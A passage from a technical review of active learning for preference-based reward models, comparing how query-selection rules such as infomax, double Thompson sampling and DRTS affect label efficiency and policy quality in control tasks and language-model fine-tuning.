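Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran a larger comparison on 12 offline tasks, with 12 seeds and 60 simulated labels per run, 5–10% of them flipped. They tested an ensemble of five, dropout, a Laplace approximation, MCMC over the last layer and their own method, PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF trains a network on a small initial set of labels and finds 200 directions that capture most of the weights' movement during training. It keeps a Gaussian over positions along those directions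 and updates it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with a straight-line approximation at the current mean. Each update uses only the newest label, which made PreferenceEKF about five times as fast as the ensemble.

The experiments compared five methods by how well their reward models predicted held-out comparisons. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection for all five, while variance and entropy each did worse than random for at least one. The variance result confirms the warning by Christiano and colleagues that a variance rule can hurt. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as the other methods, including when every method used only five reward functions.

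Better predictions did not clearly lead to better policies. Over five seeds, policies trained on the reward models from all the active methods had similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. The test may have been insensitive, because its tasks come from a collection where Shin and colleagues found that many tasks barely depend on the reward.

The two studies seem to disagree about information gain, which Shin and colleagues found less reliable than votes. The labels may explain part of the disagreement. An error-free labeller answers correctly even when two segments are nearly tied, so information gain has no label noise to avoid. With noisy labels, answers about near-ties are mostly noise, and a rule that accounts for this should do better. The studies also measured different outcomes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

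### Why the gains are small

Das and colleagues prove that in some problems, a learner that picks situations uniformly at random stays a fixed distance from the best policy with high probability. Their proof uses the chance of never drawing from a rare set of situations, which is (1 − 1/N)^T after T labels if the set has probability 1/N. For N = 1,000 and T = 100, this is 0.90. Many benchmark tasks have no such rare but decisive situation. If the goal is to run forward, almost any two clips give some information about the reward, so an acquisition rule has less room to improve on random selection.

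Poor uncertainty estimates are the most tested explanation. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, replacing an ensemble with dropout turned a median gain into a median loss, and Zhou and Biyik's five methods responded differently to the same selection rule. Small ensembles also estimate the spread poorly, so the highest-variance pairs in a large pool are partly those with the largest estimation errors. Shin and colleagues tested ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 members and found little consistent benefit beyond 7. However, a constant reward gave a higher return than any of these ensembles on the task they used, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ensemble size.

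Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error on one task, over three seeds. However, its assumptions differ slightly from those of Bradley–Terry. PreferenceEKF gives every label a variance of 0.07, but under Bradley–Terry a label for a tied pair has a variance of 0.25. It therefore treats a near-tie as at least 3.5 times as informative as it is.

**Redundant batches.** Choosing many pairs at once can yield a batch of near-copies. In the example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the first answer gives 0.53 bits, but asking again adds only 0.21. Ten copies scored separately would total 5.3 bits, although at most 1 bit remains to be learned about which of the two functions is right. Lee and colleagues labelled 100 or 200 pairs per session and tried to avoid redundancy by first selecting uncertain pairs and then spreading them out. This did worse than selecting on uncertainty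 alone. The test was fair but covered only one remedy on one task, and that remedy measured distance between raw states, which may poorly predict whether two questions overlap.

Pairs that the reward model is uncertain about are often close calls for the labeller too. Lee and colleagues simulated a labeller who marks nearly equal segments as ties, and found that choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties but still led to higher returns. A tie can be informative if the reward functions had confidently predicted opposite answers. But people, unlike a simulated labeller, may not understand the clips. Christiano and colleagues' agent failed to learn to pass the first level of Qbert from human feedback, and they suspected that the short clips had confused the labellers.

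Few studies have tested query selection with people. Shin and colleagues ran a pilot with six participants, in which choosing queries by ensemble vote worked best for teaching a maze goal. But each participant had answered 100 random queries in advance, and the rule chose among those. Zhou and Biyik found that none of their methods fitted crowd-sourced labels well. They attribute this to annotators' differing preferences, which a posterior over one reward function doesn't represent.

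**Segments the policy no longer visits.** A rule that searches all past behaviour can use labels on early, clumsy movements that have little bearing on the current policy. The failure of start-only labels in Pong shows that the source of the labels matters, but Christiano and colleagues did not test whether the variance rule favoured outdated clips. Lee and colleagues drew candidates from all stored behaviour and did not compare this with drawing only recent segments. Outdated segments can't fully explain the small gains from choosing comparisons, since gains were also small on fixed data sets, where no policy is training during labelling. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that PEBBLE can need fewer labels when the policy gets a bonus for visiting states where the reward is uncertain. The bonus has the opposite sign to the penalties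 used against overoptimisation, because here new labels can correct the reward model before the policy is final.

Two reinforcement learning runs with the same reward can produce very different policies. If returns vary between runs by 20% of their mean and better queries raise the average return by 10%, detecting the gain with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 63 runs of each rule. The studies above used between 3 and 12. Results also depend on the policy-learning algorithm. When Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, dropout did better than ensembles. Predictions on held-out comparisons are a less noisy measure than returns, and Zhou and Biyik could distinguish the methods by these predictions but not by returns. But a reward model can improve on held-out comparisons without improving in the places a policy will exploit,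 so showing that choosing the queries was worthwhile would still require returns from many more runs.

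## Choosing which comparisons to label for language models

In control tasks and games, choosing which pairs to label usually gave small gains. For language models, reported results range from no gain in 2022 to a tenfold reduction in the labels needed in 2024 and 2026. The studies differ in their models, labellers, baselines and tests, so better uncertainty estimates may explain only part of the improvement.

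### No gain on human comparisons

In 2022, Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a 417-million-parameter language model on human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They had 92,858 labelled comparisons and revealed each label only when the algorithm selected that comparison. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tested three rules against random selection: the entropy rule, the variance rule, and a version of Thompson sampling that picks a random ensemble member and selects the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

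Over five random seeds, none of the rules was significantly more accurate than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and on news articles, which the reward models had not seen in training.

Gleave and Irving considered three explanations: the uncertainty estimates might be poor, the rules might use them badly, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative. To check the estimates, they trained an oracle reward model on all the human labels and drew synthetic labels from its predictions, so they knew the true probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, but the disagreement gave little indication of which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty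 estimates were largely responsible.

By a rough calculation, such estimates can help only a little. The calculation assumes that a pair's error is a proxy for how informative its label would be, and that estimates and errors are both roughly Gaussian. Choosing the top pair of 16 with a perfect estimate would then give an error 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, on average. With an estimate that has a correlation of 0.36 with the error, the chosen pair would be only 0.64 standard deviations above the mean.

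The task also left little room for improvement. With all 92,858 labels, the same model agreed with the labellers on 61.8% (±3 points) of test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Gleave and Irving add that their set-up may understate the benefit of active learning, because the program could only choose among existing pairs of summaries. New pairs might have been more informative.

### Choosing among newly written responses

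Later studies let the program choose which responses to compare. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that an approximate posterior does not make exact Thompson sampling feasible, because there are too many possible responses to find the best one under a sampled reward function. Practical methods therefore search only a short list of responses that a language model has written.

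Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Google's Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt. Their reward model was an epistemic neural network made of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen last-layer features. The labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. It sampled each label from its Bradley–Terry probability. They compared four ways of choosing a pair:

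- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward head without uncertainty estimates and favours high-scoring responses.
- Infomax is the variance rule, applied to the ten heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes each one's favourite response, redrawing the second head if the favourites coincide.

For example, if six of the ten heads rank answer A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first, double Thompson sampling compares A with B about 71% of the time, A with C 22% and B with C 8%.

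To test each reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to select the best of 100 responses to new prompts, then measured how often the simulated labeller would prefer that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best over five seeds, and needed only about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting labels on responses that would never be chosen.

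Double Thompson sampling clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best of the rules without uncertainty estimates. It also used ten heads instead of one, and averaging alone could have improved the reward. However, the single head and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well. The ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly, which is evidence that its uncertainty was meaningful.

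The tenfold figure needs some caution because each agent trained on only its latest 3,200 comparisons. An agent with 30,000 passive labels no longer trained on most of them, though they had already affected its weights, while an agent with about 3,000 labels still trained on all of them. The win-rate curves also flattened as labels accumulated, so a small difference in win rate corresponded to a large difference in labels. For example, if passive exploration gains half a point between 3,000 and 30,000 labels, a rule that is half a point better at 3,000 matches its final win rate with 90% fewer labels.

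Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a separate reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm chose the pair with the highest variance across 100 heads with random prior functions. This infomax rule did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may work better here because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of its 16 responses are too poor to be worth labeling.

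With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. Offline training collects every label on the original model's responses, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects three changes combined: labels cover the current policy's responses, the heads choose the pairs, and a small positive constant added to each training signal prevents the collapse in performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods.

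Asghari and colleagues' intermediate baseline, online training with a random pair from the same 16 responses, comes close to isolating the effect of choosing pairs by uncertainty. It used a linear reward head instead of a multilayer one, but they found that a multilayer head didn't improve the other algorithms. They report that choosing pairs by uncertainty gave a large further improvement, which they show as curves without saying how many labels it saved.

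They also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold reduction. To get this figure, they fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), choosing a and b separately for each method. The projection extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000. It also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every win-rate curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If offline training levels off too, the ratio of labels is meaningless.

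**A Laplace posterior over the head.** Cercola and colleagues used Pythia with 70 million parameters, the smallest language model in these studies, and a Laplace approximation over a head of about 512 weights. Another reward model, PairRM, labelled the comparisons. Their rule takes the best response under a draw from the posterior and pairs it with a strong or an uncertain rival. A parameter α sets the balance between strength and uncertainty, from 0 (only uncertainty) to 1 (only strength).

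With 1,400 labels and three runs, the best setting, α = 0.5, reached 59.7% accuracy on new comparisons, against 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive for three runs. With 3,500 labels and a single run, α = 1 reached 63.5% and random pairs 54.9%. Random pairs did slightly worse here than with 1,400 labels, so training noise or an unstable baseline probably accounts for part of the 8.6-point gap.

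It is also hard to tell from these results how much the posterior helped. At α = 0, accuracy was 59.6% with 1,400 labels and 58.7% with 3,500. The setting that did best with more labels uses the posterior only to choose the first response. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is fairly accurate, but pairing strong responses may have been useful by itself. The team also fine-tuned the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights, while treating only the head as uncertain, so the posterior doesn't cover most of the weights the labels were changing.

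### Covering the range of prompts

Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues selected the responses to compare but not the prompts. A program that also selects prompts can use its limited labels on near-copies, such as many legal prompts that are all about whether to cite statutes.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, choose which comparisons to label with a method called BAL-PM. According to *RewardUQ*, the method estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of small heads on a pretrained model's features. BAL-PM favours both comparisons with high epistemic uncertainty and prompts that increase the entropy of the set chosen so far, which keeps the set varied.

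As a simplified example with two topics, suppose the program has chosen nine cooking prompts and one legal prompt, so the entropy over topics is 0.47 bits. Another cooking prompt would lower it to 0.44 bits, and another legal prompt would raise it to 0.68. BAL-PM needs no topic labels because it measures the spread of prompts in the base language model's feature space. The entropy term also needs no preference labels, so it can guide the selection before the uncertainty estimates are reliable.

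Melo and colleagues report that the entropy term was crucial in preventing redundant choices. BAL-PM substantially reduced the number of labels they needed and beat earlier Bayesian selection rules. They also note that if nonsensical prompts are scattered across the feature space rather than clustered, each one looks new, and the entropy term rewards choosing it. This is a version of the noisy-television problem, in which a novelty-seeking program gets stuck watching static. A developer who draws prompts from real users would need to filter out such text first.

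Mehta and colleagues' dropout method also chooses prompts, and it trains the policy by DPO without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried updating a policy directly, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with online training that used a reward model. They did not examine dropout separately, so the result is better evidence about training without a reward model than about using dropout to choose what to label.

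### When uncertainty rules lose to random selection

The broadest comparison of selection rules found nearly the opposite of the 2024 result. Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback, which collects responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 open language models in 12 families. An ensemble of small heads predicts the rewards, a rule chooses two responses, and a large language model judges them. They then discarded the ensemble and used the resulting comparisons to train a new reward model and, with DPO, a policy. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2 and the policy on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general helpfulness.

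Rules that look for a wide gap in quality between two responses were tested alongside double Thompson sampling and infomax. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response under one draw from the posterior with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance that one response beats the other. Two other rules don't use uncertainty. MaxMin has the judge score every response and pairs the best with the worst, while DeltaQwen pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

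The table gives the gain over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, using the roughly 60,000 prompts of the UltraFeedback data set. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the policy score and 0.02 in the reward-model score as significant.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
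| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | All | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good responses but then compared them with each other, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a weak and noisy training signal. DPO may add to the problem because it lowers the probability of the losing response relative to the winner. If the loser was nearly as good, the policy learns to avoid a good answer.

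The rules that worked best for training a policy favour pairs with a wide reward gap, whose labels should narrow a Bradley–Terry posterior the least. A developer who needs a data set for DPO should probably choose pairs for their usefulness as training data, which is a different goal from reducing uncertainty about the reward.

Infomax's poor showing may come partly from how Melikidze and colleagues computed its score. They combined separate reward intervals for the two responses, which ignores errors the two rewards share. Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues instead had each head score both responses, and the two methods can choose quite different pairs.

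Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 chosen at random or by double Thompson sampling, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the complete data set without active selection. These methods reduce only the number of judgements, since 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

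The evidence that uncertainty produced these gains is weak, because MaxMin and DeltaQwen matched or nearly matched DRTS on the policy tests without using a posterior. The reward ensemble clearly does reduce judging, since DRTS needs only two judged responses per prompt and MaxMin needs all of them judged. A single reward model could reduce judging as much by pairing its highest-scoring response with its lowest, but Melikidze and colleagues did not include this rule among the nine they compared.

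### What could explain the change since 2022

| Study | Choice for each label | Uncertainty estimate | Labeller | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing pairs | Ensemble of fine-tuned models | People | No significant gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 responses | 10 heads, frozen backbone | Reward model | About a tenth of the labels |
| Cercola and colleagues | List of responses | Laplace over the last layer | Reward model | 59.7% against 56.1% accuracy |
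| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 responses | Small heads, frozen backbone | Language model | A sixth of the labels or less |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses | 100 heads with random priors | Reward model | Under a tenth of the labels |

I think the most important difference is how the reward models were tested. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on comparisons from the same source as the pool, so randomly selected training data matched the test by construction. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested which reward model could pick the best of 100 responses, which favors accuracy on the top few. Double Thompson sampling collects comparisons among those top responses. The same rule did worse than random selection on RewardBench 2, which doesn't concentrate on one model's best answers.

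Choosing from more candidate pairs helps even when the uncertainty estimate is weak. In the earlier calculation, choosing from 100 independent candidates instead of 16 raises the expected gain from 0.64 to 0.90 standard deviations. Gleave and Irving's program chose from 16 pairs, but 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, 30 form 435 and 100 form 4,950.

Choosing which responses to compare also avoids wasted labels. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." They chose these pairs with the initial reward model, before any labels had arrived, when the heads were essentially random functions of the language model's features. Such functions tend to disagree most about responses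 whose features differ most, so some of the benefit may come from avoiding near-duplicates, which a simple distance between features could also do.

Gleave and Irving (2022) suspected that fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model makes them too similar to measure uncertainty. But the later ensembles share even more, because every head uses the same features. If their gains do come from uncertainty, Gleave and Irving's explanation is incomplete. Stronger features could make a small head's uncertainty more useful, as the results of *RewardUQ* suggest, but none of the selection studies isolates the effect of the backbone.

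The simulated labellers in the DeepMind studies are noisy. Dwaracherla and colleagues report that their simulator gives the same label twice only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a typical split of about 75 to 25. But the noise has exactly the Bradley–Terry form that the reward model assumes, and one fixed reward function produces every label. With real annotators, a rule that seeks out disagreement may pick pairs on which people differ in taste, and more labels won't resolve those differences.

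Noise in the human labels can't explain the whole 2022 result either, because uncertainty was only weakly linked to error even when Gleave and Irving used the oracle's labels. But they tested the selection rules only on human labels, so it isn't known whether those rules would have beaten random selection with the oracle's labels.

The larger label savings come from comparisons with baselines that lack obvious improvements. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold saving against offline training, which never collects labels on the improved policy's responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a passive baseline of random pairs from a single fixed model, which include many near-duplicates. The gains may be large over stronger baselines that don't use uncertainty, such as online training with random pairs, but the papers report no comparable label counts.

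None of these language-model studies changes only the method of estimating uncertainty while keeping the backbone, candidates, labeller and selection rule fixed. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare infomax with double Thompson sampling on the same kind of ensemble, and Melikidze and colleagues also vary the rule but keep the ensemble. *RewardUQ* compares uncertainty methods under one protocol but doesn't use them to choose which comparisons to label. These studies therefore don't show whether a Laplace head would choose better comparisons than an ensemble of heads on the same backbone, or whether either would choose better ones than dropout.

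### From a better reward model to a better policy

Several of the studies did not train a policy. Gleave and Irving measured only the accuracy of the reward model, as did Cercola and colleagues. Melo and colleagues leave the effect on preference optimisation to future work. Dwaracherla and colleagues used best-of-100 sampling, which tests whether the reward model chooses better responses but applies only 3.6 nats of optimisation, far less than reinforcement learning can.

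Asghari and colleagues trained the policy and evaluated it with the same simulator that supplied the labels. This fairly tests whether the policy learned the simulator's preferences, but it can't show whether people would prefer the responses too. Learning the simulator's biases would also raise the policy's score.

Melikidze and colleagues give the only direct evidence on whether selection rules that improve the reward model also improve the policy. Infomax produced a better reward model than random selection, though the difference was just within the noise, and a clearly worse DPO policy. DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Across their nine selection rules and the original UltraFeedback pairs, the rank correlation between policy score and reward-model score is about 0.2, or about 0.7 without DeltaQwen.

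The results also depend on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better than with DPO, though only with large data sets. DeltaQwen did much worse. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules with all three algorithms and reached their best scores with far fewer comparisons than the others. These policies learned directly from the labels, not from the new reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model trained on well-chosen comparisons would produce a better policy through PPO or GRPO.
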